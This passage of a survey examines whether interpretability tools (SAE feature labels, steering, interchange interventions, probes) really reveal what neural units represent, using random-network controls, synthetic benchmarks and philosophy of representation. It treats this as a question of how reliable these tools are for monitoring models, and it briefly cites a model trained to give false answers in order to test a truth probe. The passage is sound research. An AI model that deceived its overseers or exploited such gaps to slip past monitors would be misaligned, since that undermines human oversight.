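Even if the edited network failed only at buzzsaws, the direction might track how buzzsaws usually look rather than buzzsaws themselves. The network once mistook its own crouching character, grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and its estimated chance of success fell from 94 to 85 percent. The researchers suspect that the network recognises objects by small patterns of pixels. Within the game, blinding it to such a pattern would cause nearly the same failures as blinding it to buzzsaws. Telling the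 two apart would require tests with buzzsaws drawn in an unfamiliar style, or with harmless objects that have the same pattern.

### Wrong labels that steering seems to confirm

Changing a unit can affect the output in the expected way even if the unit tracks only a correlate of the concept. Amplifying a feature for the word "coffee" would probably make a model write about coffee, as would amplifying a feature for the drink. Steering on reasoning features has the same weakness.

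In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated parts of Anthropic's work using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 29 has the automatic label "references to coffee", but it fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Given the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally continued with a coffin. When they suppressed the feature, it wrote about a casket instead. If they had tested suppression only on prompts about drinks, the disappearance of coffee would have seemed to confirm the label.

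The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was similarly wrong for another feature. That feature also activates on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word from a sentence about camera settings. In both cases, steering helped reveal the error because the researchers chose a prompt that separated the concept from the word.

Other features behaved as expected from their labels. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it changed the model's description of a Swedish breakfast product from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as expected.

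The strength of steering often made a difference. With a feature for coffee and health at strength 5, the model named coffee as its favourite drink. At 6 and 8 it named tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. (These numbers multiply the feature's direction, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's multiples of a maximum.)

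Not all of these odd results count against the labels. The model chooses its words partly at random, so some changes may be due to chance. Ronge and colleagues also did not compare the tennis feature with random directions of similar strength, which might also have changed baseball to soccer. A label can be right even when steering produces a different word, as with the feature for "primary" that made a model write "school". The study chose its examples by hand, so it shows that labels and effects can disagree but not how often they do.

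Ronge and colleagues suggest focusing more on what happens when someone changes a feature and less on what the feature represents. That may be enough to control a model's output, but monitoring a model requires inferring what is happening from its activations without changing them.

Even a large effect that fits a feature's label may fit other labels too. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it answered that it had, although it could not. Amplifying either a feature for internal conflict or one for openness and honesty made it answer that it still remembered the word. Someone who saw only this change in the output could not tell which feature the researchers had amplified.

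### Swaps that open an unused path

Interchange interventions avoid choosing arbitrary strengths, but they can also mislead when researchers swap a direction instead of a whole layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes one number x and has three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = x, and has no effect on the output.
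- h₂ = 0 for every input, but would affect the output if it changed.
- h₃ = x, and passes the number to the output.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Suppose a researcher wants to make the network treat the input 1 as 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5. Replacing h₃ in the first set with its value from the second gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as intended.

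The swap can also be made along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2. The two inputs differ along it by 4 ÷ √2, so the swap adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly, although h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ never changes on any real input. The difference along this direction comes from h₁, and the swap adds part of it to h₂, which does affect the output.

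The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that some attention heads signal the repeated name's position in the first sentence, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. An MLP layer between them seemed to contribute little.

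The team searched automatically for a single direction in that MLP layer that, when swapped, would make the model choose the wrong name. They did the same for the residual stream, which does carry the signal. The first measure in the table is the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. Zero means no change, and more than 100 percent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

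| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Wrong answers after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect on its own | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect on its own | 127.5% | 63.1% |

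Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, while swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. This is a good reason to doubt that the layer normally supplies the signal. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the team removed the part that cannot influence the output by itself, as expected if that part played the role of h₁. An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect. There are therefore many ways for an automatic search to find a direction that combines a part with no effect and a part that changes the output.

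Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent success in some of their own work, and conclude that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half still matters, because three such components together could change the answer.

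Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for a false path would reject h₃, the neuron that actually carries the number. Part of the h₃ direction has no effect on the output, because a rise in h₃ can cancel a fall in h₂. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

But this calculation uses a vector of length about 0.45, while Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would strengthen their objection, yet with the correct length the output is 5 and h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because both directions leave the same remainder after rescaling. The small network therefore doesn't show that the test rejects good directions or that it catches bad ones.

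Their more basic objection is that these effects are real facts about the network and should not be called illusions. One can describe the small network as computing x − x + x, where two copies of the input normally cancel and the third reaches the output. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is arbitrary in their example, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a real model would contain such a cancelling pair.

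The direction in the MLP layer varies with the position of the names, so a monitor could read the position from it. But the successful swap does not show that GPT-2 normally uses that direction to predict a name.

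## Testing the checks on random networks and known answers

The dispute over GPT-2's MLP layer is hard to settle because nobody has an independent account of which directions the model uses. Most labels have the same problem, so researchers also need to test the checks themselves. To see whether units fail a check when there is nothing to find, they can run it on a network that has learned no concepts, such as one with random weights (a negative control). To see whether units pass when there is something to find, they can use data or a network for which they already know the right answer (a positive control). They need the negative control to detect a check that every unit passes, and the positive control to detect one that every unit fails. The search for counterexamples to reasoning features, which no feature survived, lacked a positive control.

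### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used ordinary trained models and several versions with random weights, including the models before training. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

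For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features and then took the fuzzing test, in which it judged whether the marked tokens were the ones on which a feature fires. In the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. Only the control with random inputs scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

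An SAE can find features for single words even in a random network, because the network still receives the same numbers each time a word appears, and its weights largely preserve the differences between words. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …, which has the same number of terms and the same coefficients. One feature from an untrained model fires on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its automatic label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", although only the first of these uses refers to people.

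Scores on the fuzzing test collapsed when words no longer had consistent inputs, so the test does measure something. But a high score shows only that a describable pattern makes the feature fire, and that pattern may be a single word that the network has not processed.

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in how many tokens each feature responds to. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token i, its entropy in bits is

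entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature's entropy is 0 if all its activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks and stayed lower in the random ones. It can't replace the fuzzing test, because features in the control with random inputs also had high entropy, firing on many unrelated tokens. The trained networks differed in that some of their features fired on many different tokens and still fitted their labels.

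### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Several of them had earlier made the case for reasoning features. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some weights at or near their random starting values, and compared these with fully trained SAEs. The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma:

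| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Output directions random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Output directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Input weights random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probe column shows how accurately the best single feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, the team swapped in feature values from another input, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

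Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal. Automatic labels scored 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the baseline whose output directions stayed near their random start. Only about 30 percent of the features with random input weights scored above 0.7.

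The SAE that did best at editing is also only partly random. Its output directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which leaves a lot of room to learn. If r is a starting direction and f is a real concept's direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in a space this large have a similarity of about 0.02. The input weights are also free to learn to detect the concept. When the team raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 with f, the editing score fell to 0.681, still not far below the trained SAE's score.

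The editing results from other layers add little. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the target fact and about 1 for the others, or 0.5 on average. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a random baseline could nearly match them without changing anything.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six common benchmarks on two damaged copies of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In the first copy, Chanin shuffled the output directions, so every feature fired exactly as before but contributed another feature's direction. The second copy had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

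| What the benchmark measures | Original | Shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well five features predict a concept | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| The same, on a larger set of concepts | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| How well automatic labels predict firing | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Whether features can edit one fact and spare others | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Whether removing features harms a probe for one class and spares others | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
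| Whether removing a correlate's features corrects a probe that relies on it | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The top three benchmarks use only the features' activations, so attaching an SAE's output directions to the wrong features doesn't lower its scores on them. The other three involve changing features, and their scores collapsed. Using activations alone may also explain why random output directions lowered the probing scores of Korznikov's SAEs so little. The fully random SAE did worse on all six benchmarks, but someone who saw only its 0.74 on probing could easily mistake it for a weak but genuine SAE.

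### Chance matches among thousands of features

Random SAEs do fairly well on probing partly because there are so many features to choose from. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 16,384 features is related to sentiment, at a significance level of 1 percent. If none of them is, about 164 will still pass by chance. If 100 are truly related and all of them pass, about 163 others will pass by chance, so 62 percent of the features that pass will be false positives.

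A much stricter significance level would remove most of the false discoveries, but also many weak real ones. Statisticians often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for SAE features with a method called knockoffs:

1. Generate a synthetic copy of each feature, without using the sentiment labels. The copies should correlate with one another and with the other features as the originals do.
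2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all the features and copies together.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight.
4. Select the features with W of at least t, where t is the lowest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ target rate

An unrelated feature is as likely to get a smaller weight than its copy as a larger one. The number of features far below zero therefore estimates how many are equally far above zero by luck. With a target of 10 percent and these invented counts, the threshold would be 3:

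| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29 | 30% |
| 2 | 80 | 11 | 15% |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 10% |

Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target of 10 percent, the method selected 129 of them. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

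The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The classifier can give a feature little weight because other features carry the same information, and a weak but real relation can fall below the threshold. The 10 percent is also an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10 percent of these 129 are false. Even that average depends on realistic copies, and Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE features are never negative and are usually zero.

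Knockoffs also guard only against chance associations. If film reviewers use exclamation marks mostly in praise, a feature for exclamation marks is truly associated with sentiment and should pass. The method can shorten the list of candidate features, but researchers would still have to test whether each remaining one tracks sentiment or something correlated with it.

### Artificial activations with a known list of features

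Researchers can test whether a high score means an SAE has found the right features only if they know what those features are. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAE receives only the sums of the active directions, and researchers then compare the features it finds with the known directions.

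Chanin's study of benchmarks trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each on these data, and built a perfect SAE from 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. Probing scores generally rose with an SAE's true quality, and the rank correlations were between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAE had room to represent at least partly. But when probes could use 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single-feature concepts, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores on the benchmark that removes features to harm one class's probe had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality at the benchmark's usual setting.

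The benchmark about correlates easily passed the negative control, with its score falling from 0.208 to about zero on the random SAE, but testing it against a known answer exposed a fault. The benchmark trains a probe on examples where two properties always occur together, for instance where every doctor is male. It then removes the features most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much the probe improves. At the usual setting, which removes ten features, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin removed 500 features, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.64.

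Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one of these designs found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43 percent and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. If SAEs for language models behave the same way, they will tend to miss the rare things that monitors most need to detect.

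How much of this carries over to language models is uncertain. TopK's large advantage did not carry over. On Gemma, its partly random versions came about as close to the trained one as those of other designs did. Chanin's results for the benchmark about correlates also depended on the artificial data. The benchmark's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the data that differed only in how often or how strongly features fired.

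Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their data as a lower bound. The activations are sums of a few directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real network. Success here doesn't show that a design will work on a real network, because real activations may not have that structure. Some patterns do appear in both settings. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones, do well on feature quality in both despite reconstructing the activations poorly.

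### Photographs with annotated concepts

Annotated photographs allow a test on a real network, because people have recorded what each image contains. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and another image model, DINOv2. They used one set of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes and another of everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. For each concept, they chose up to three features whose combined firing best matched the annotation, and scored the match with F1.

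A feature could match an annotation by responding to something that tends to appear with the annotated concept, so the team also made pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect. For example, an image generator gave a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast, or removed an umbrella from a street. After checking, the team had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. A second score measures whether the matched features switch on when the concept appears and off when it disappears.

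Both scores dropped clearly when the team replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and the score from edited images fell almost to zero. Three existing measures failed this control on at least one collection. One of them, the MonoSemanticity score, which rates a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it, barely changed.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, offer a possible reason. The MonoSemanticity score uses another network to measure similarity, and some networks give almost any two images a high similarity. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP but 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. If the score uses CLIP, even a random set of images will look fairly coherent.

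Klotz and colleagues also measured chance matches directly. The untrained SAE matched the annotations better as it grew from 128 to 4,096 features, so they subtracted its score from those of trained SAEs of the same size. After this correction, the matching score for TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird images still improved up to 2,048 features, but the score from edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Larger SAEs apparently had more features that fired alongside an attribute without depending on it. In the everyday scenes, the feature that best matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball.

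The edited images are an imperfect standard. Features matched to attributes the edit should have left unchanged still switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for scenes. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, since reviewers rejected about 11 percent of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. The SAEs were also small, and the annotations cover only concepts someone thought to list. Even so, ordinary probes matched the annotations much better than any SAE, so the low scores do not mean the image models lacked the information.

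### Networks with a planted mechanism

Annotations show what is in an image, but not how a network uses that information. To test claims about mechanisms, researchers can set a network's weights by hand, as Makelov and colleagues did for their network with three hidden neurons. They then know every step of the computation, but the network is tiny, and critics can doubt that real models contain anything like it.

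Researchers can also train a larger network to behave in a specified way. Jayabahu's version of Gemma-2-9B was trained to give rivals false answers, which let researchers show that a truth probe had learned to track the answer the situation called for rather than the true one. Such training specifies the behaviour but not how the network produces it, so the network can test whether a probe tracks the truth but not whether an attribution graph has found the right connections. A behaviour added by a short round of extra training may also be stored differently from one learned over the whole of training, so a check that detects the added behaviour could still miss the other kind.

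## What makes a unit stand for one thing and not another

Researchers who knew every weight in a network and every step of its training could still disagree about what a unit stands for, because they could disagree about what makes a label for the unit correct.

Suppose a unit in an image network fires on photographs of horses and also on a photograph of a cow in a dark field. The unit may stand for horses, in which case firing on the cow was an error, or it may stand for "horse, or cow at night", in which case firing was correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used examples like this in the 1980s to challenge theories of what thoughts are about. He called this the disjunction problem, because the rival label joins two things with "or". Anyone who counts a unit's false alarms assumes some solution to this problem.

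### Why activation records cannot decide

Suppose the unit fires on 960 of 10,000 photographs, 900 of horses and 60 of cows at night. Its specificity is 94 percent under the label "horse" and 100 percent under "horse or cow at night". If it also misses 40 horses standing behind fences, excluding them from the label raises its sensitivity to 100 percent. Someone who always chose the best-fitting label would therefore never find a unit in error. More photographs would not help, because the label could be revised to fit them as well.

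Measuring information instead of counting firings leads to the same difficulty. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right. But each position still produces its own visual state, so these states carry as much information about position as before, and a theory that considers only information gives no grounds for calling them wrong.

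Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that when two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways, the similarity does not show what any internal state represents. They are responding to a claim about large models. Different models' arrangements become more similar as the models grow, and some researchers think the models are converging on the structure of reality. But two networks that both mistook cows at night for horses would also arrange inputs more similarly because of their shared mistake.

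The same gap can make a sound concept look like several unrelated ones. A network may have a single concept of a horse that it sometimes misapplies to cows at night or a brown sofa in fog. A researcher who found all three among a unit's top photographs might call the unit polysemantic. If an SAE then split the unit into a "horse" feature and a "cow at night" feature, the labels would look cleaner, but they would hide the network's error of classifying a cow as a horse.

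One obvious repair is to count only what makes the unit fire under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives three objections, using a mental state that dogs cause:

- Even in good light, the image of a dog on the retina causes the state as surely as the dog does, so the state might stand for the image.
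- The state might stand for "dog in good light".
- Even if the state stands for dogs in good light, something else must explain why it still does so in the dark.

The encyclopedia reports no agreed solution to the disjunction problem. Proposed solutions also tend to assume that something already has a meaning.

### What training selected the unit for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases the standard for error on history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist today because pumping kept earlier animals alive, so pumping is their function and the noise is a by-product. A heart that stops still has that function but is failing to perform it. Teleosemantics applies this idea to meaning. A state stands for whatever it has the function of indicating, and it is wrong when it occurs without that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental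 Content* notes that these theories treat such functions as matters of descriptive fact, not value judgments.

For a neural network, training can play the role of evolution. Suppose the network gives the right answer, "cow", a probability of 0.7 with the horse unit set to zero, but only 0.2 when the unit fires. Training commonly measures loss as −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer, so the firing raises the loss on this photograph from 0.36 to 1.61. Training changes the weights to reduce loss, so any photographs of cows at night in the training set pushed the weights towards keeping the unit silent. The firing therefore counts as an error. It could have survived training because it adds so little to the average loss, only about 0.00001 if one photograph in 100,000 shows such a cow.

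If the training set contained no cows at night, training put no pressure on the unit to distinguish them from horses. A defender of teleosemantics can still answer that the unit stands for "horse", because training kept the unit for firing on horses, and cows at night played no part in that. The heart supports this reply, since pumping and thumping always occurred together, yet only pumping explains why hearts exist.

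The reply is weaker when the two candidates always appeared together, as the trams and rails did. The labellers meant trams, and would presumably have given the same label to a tram on the back of a lorry. But the training process used only the labels, so it would have produced the same network if the labellers had been marking rails.

Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar case, whether a frog that snaps at small dark things, most of which are flies, is detecting flies or black dots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the view that evolution selected the frog's eye for locating black dots, which fed frogs because flies look like black dots. Some philosophers accept that such cases have no single right answer. Commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan wrote that neither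 informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as the ones people assume.

A single unit may also have no function of its own. Suppose a network answers "horse" when at least two of three units fire. All three fire on horses, but the first also fires on pianos, the second on bridges and the third on cows at night. Only one unit fires on each of these, so the network never mistakes them for horses. Stopping the third unit from firing on cows would not make the network more accurate, so the selection account gives no reason to call that firing an error. Training does adjust each weight separately, but the size and direction of each adjustment depend on the rest of the network.

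The answer also depends on the kind of unit, because SAE features and probes are trained separately from the network. A probe therefore has a function in Millikan's sense, but that function is weak evidence of what the network represents.

On this account, no measurement of the finished network can settle what a unit stands for. Landau and Keren discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a man. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's view its states stand for nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's view is less strict because it allows functions to come from learning, so the copy's states would begin to stand for things once it learned from its successes and failures. A network whose weights came from a random number generator would be in the same position as the copy, even if its weights exactly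 matched those of a trained network.

To apply the selection account, researchers would need to search the training data for cases that fit one candidate label but not another. They could then use saved copies of the network from different stages of training to measure whether the unit's firing on those cases raised or lowered the loss. If there were no such cases, they could add some, continue training and see whether the unit stopped firing on them. That would show what the unit responds to after the new training, which may differ from what the original training selected it for.

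### What the network goes on to predict

On the prediction account, a state is mistaken when it leads to false predictions. For example, someone who takes a dark shape for a horse expects to see a mane when the lights come on. If they see a cow instead, they were wrong, whatever the history of their brain.

This account can assign different meanings to units that fire on the same photographs. Suppose a network predicts the next frame of a video, and one of its units fires at dark shapes, half of them horses and half cows. If the network treats the unit as a sign of "horse or cow at night", it should predict a mane with about 50 percent confidence. If it predicts a mane with 98 percent confidence, it is treating every such shape as a horse and is wrong about the cows. The account needs no training records, and it implies that the swamp copy makes the same mistakes as the original man. It also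 covers mistakes about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as mistaking a comet for a star.

This approach works less well for an image classifier, which makes no prediction about how the animal will look in better light. Its horse unit leads only to the answer "horse". Calling that answer wrong assumes that it stands for horses, and not for horses or anything else that triggers it, so the disjunction problem arises again at the output. The approach works better for the game-playing agent that mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw. The agent's estimated chance of success fell, and the actual success rate in such situations could show that the new estimate was too low.

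The predictions also come from the whole network. Another unit may detect darkness and lower the network's confidence that a shape is a horse, in which case the horse unit's own contribution is unclear. Researchers therefore need to change the horse unit while leaving the rest of the network alone and measure how the predictions change. Reading the unit's weights can suggest which predictions to check. In a language model, they could swap the unit's value between two passages about shapes in a dark field and compare the probabilities of "neighed" and "mooed".

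### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas like these into experiments. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property on a given task:

| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs |
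| Use | The network uses the information for the task | Removing the information makes the output worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Correcting the information improves a wrong output in the expected way |

Carrying information about something is weak evidence that a unit stands for it. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with a device that, if good enough, might work out a word from the ripples that block letters make in a pond.

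To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties keep their predictions. Harding discusses a model completing "The man with the children". Before the change, the model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the activations carry the information that the subject is singular, removing it should bring both probabilities towards 50 percent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular. The researcher has disturbed other information, probably about tense.

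To illustrate the test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, this supports the explanation that BERT made the mistake because it misrepresented the word.

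In the cow example, the test supports reading the unit as "horse". Changing the unit's value to one that means "no horse" should move the network's answer towards "cow". If the unit instead means "horse or cow at night", its value is already right, and the network's wrong answer remains unexplained. But "cow" counts as an improvement only because someone has set the network the task of naming animals. Harding treats representation as relative to a chosen task and deliberately sets aside whether a network's states have meanings independent of people's purposes. This task-relative account is often sufficient for a monitor, because its designers have a task in mind.

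These tests can't be done perfectly, because nobody can train probes for every other property, and changing one property often changes others correlated with it. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot separate two properties that were correlated in training, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate the misrepresentation test as an interchange intervention, which is easier to run. It copies activations from an input that has the property to one that lacks it. Passing shows that the activations can cause a mistake, but almost any unit that passes the test of use would also pass this one. Passing also doesn't show that a naturally occurring mistake, such as the one about "waltzes", comes from misrepresentation. Harding adds that copying assumes the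 activations from the first input are correct.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that Harding's third criterion is unnecessary. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman points out that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who lines up an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Yetman also argues that knowledge represents the world but cannot be false, since a false belief is not knowledge.

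The two maps show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success. But both maps meet the criterion, which requires only that mistakes be possible, and the second map is in fact mostly wrong. The point about knowledge is harder to answer, though one can reply that a state that counts as knowledge could have been a mistake if the world had been different.

Dropping the criterion makes it harder to choose a label. Yetman's own conditions are that a state must carry usable information about something and help cause reliable behaviour related to that thing. The horse unit seems to meet these conditions for both "horse" and "horse or cow at night". Yetman's case against tying representation to a single task is stronger. A map of Toronto explains how someone finds their way between any two places in the city, and a unit's label should likewise help explain what the network does on many tasks.

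### A role in a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider what gives a unit in the middle of a computation its meaning, assuming that the inputs and outputs already have theirs. Their example is a puzzle with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple procedure checks each pair and then compares the results:

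| First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Matches | Differs | 1 | 0 | No |
| Differs | Matches | 0 | 1 | No |
| Differs | Differs | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The procedure is a causal model because it predicts what happens when someone changes a variable. For example, setting B₂ to 0 when both pairs match should change the answer from "yes" to "no". A unit stands for "the second pair matches" if it plays the same part in the network as B₂ does in the procedure. Researchers can test this with interchange interventions, using the table to predict the results.

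In a small network that they describe, two neurons together play the part of B₁. If the objects in the first pair have the codes x₁ and x₂, the neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are zero when the codes are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. A single neuron cannot fill the role of B₁, because h₁ is also zero whenever x₂ is larger. In a network trained on the puzzle, Geiger and others had earlier found no group of neurons that filled these roles, but they did find directions in the same layer that did.

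The disjunction problem reappears when the fit is imperfect. Suppose the network treats one pair of different objects as a match and gives the wrong answer. The simple procedure implies that the unit for B₂ misrepresented the pair. A longer procedure, in which B₂ means "the second pair matches, or it is this odd pair", fits the network perfectly and implies no mistake. Geiger and colleagues accept that a unit in the middle of a network can misrepresent something only if there are grounds for preferring a simpler, less accurate model. They suggest the grounds could be that simpler models predict better, or that a larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and corrects them.

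Predicting when a unit fires favors the simpler label only if the unit's mistakes are irregular. Suppose a test set has 60 cows at night. If the horse unit fires on 3 of them, "horse" is wrong about 3 and "horse or cow at night" is wrong about 57. If the unit fires on all 60, the longer label is right about all of them and will probably be right about the next such cow too. A mistake the network makes reliably would then become part of what the unit stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists reliable misrepresentation among the general objections to causal theories. Safety researchers need to know about reliable mistakes, so they would have to judge them against the task the network is meant to do.

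Another weakness is that almost any causal model can be made to fit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others about matching the parts of a network to the variables of a procedure. If researchers may match them using any function, however complicated, then under mild assumptions every network that gives the right answers counts as implementing every procedure for getting them. The functions are so contrived that Sutter's team found them hard to learn in practice. The usual safeguard is to allow only linear functions, which amounts to looking for directions. This may be too strict, since some small networks trained to repeat sequences store an item's position in the length of a vector instead of its direction.

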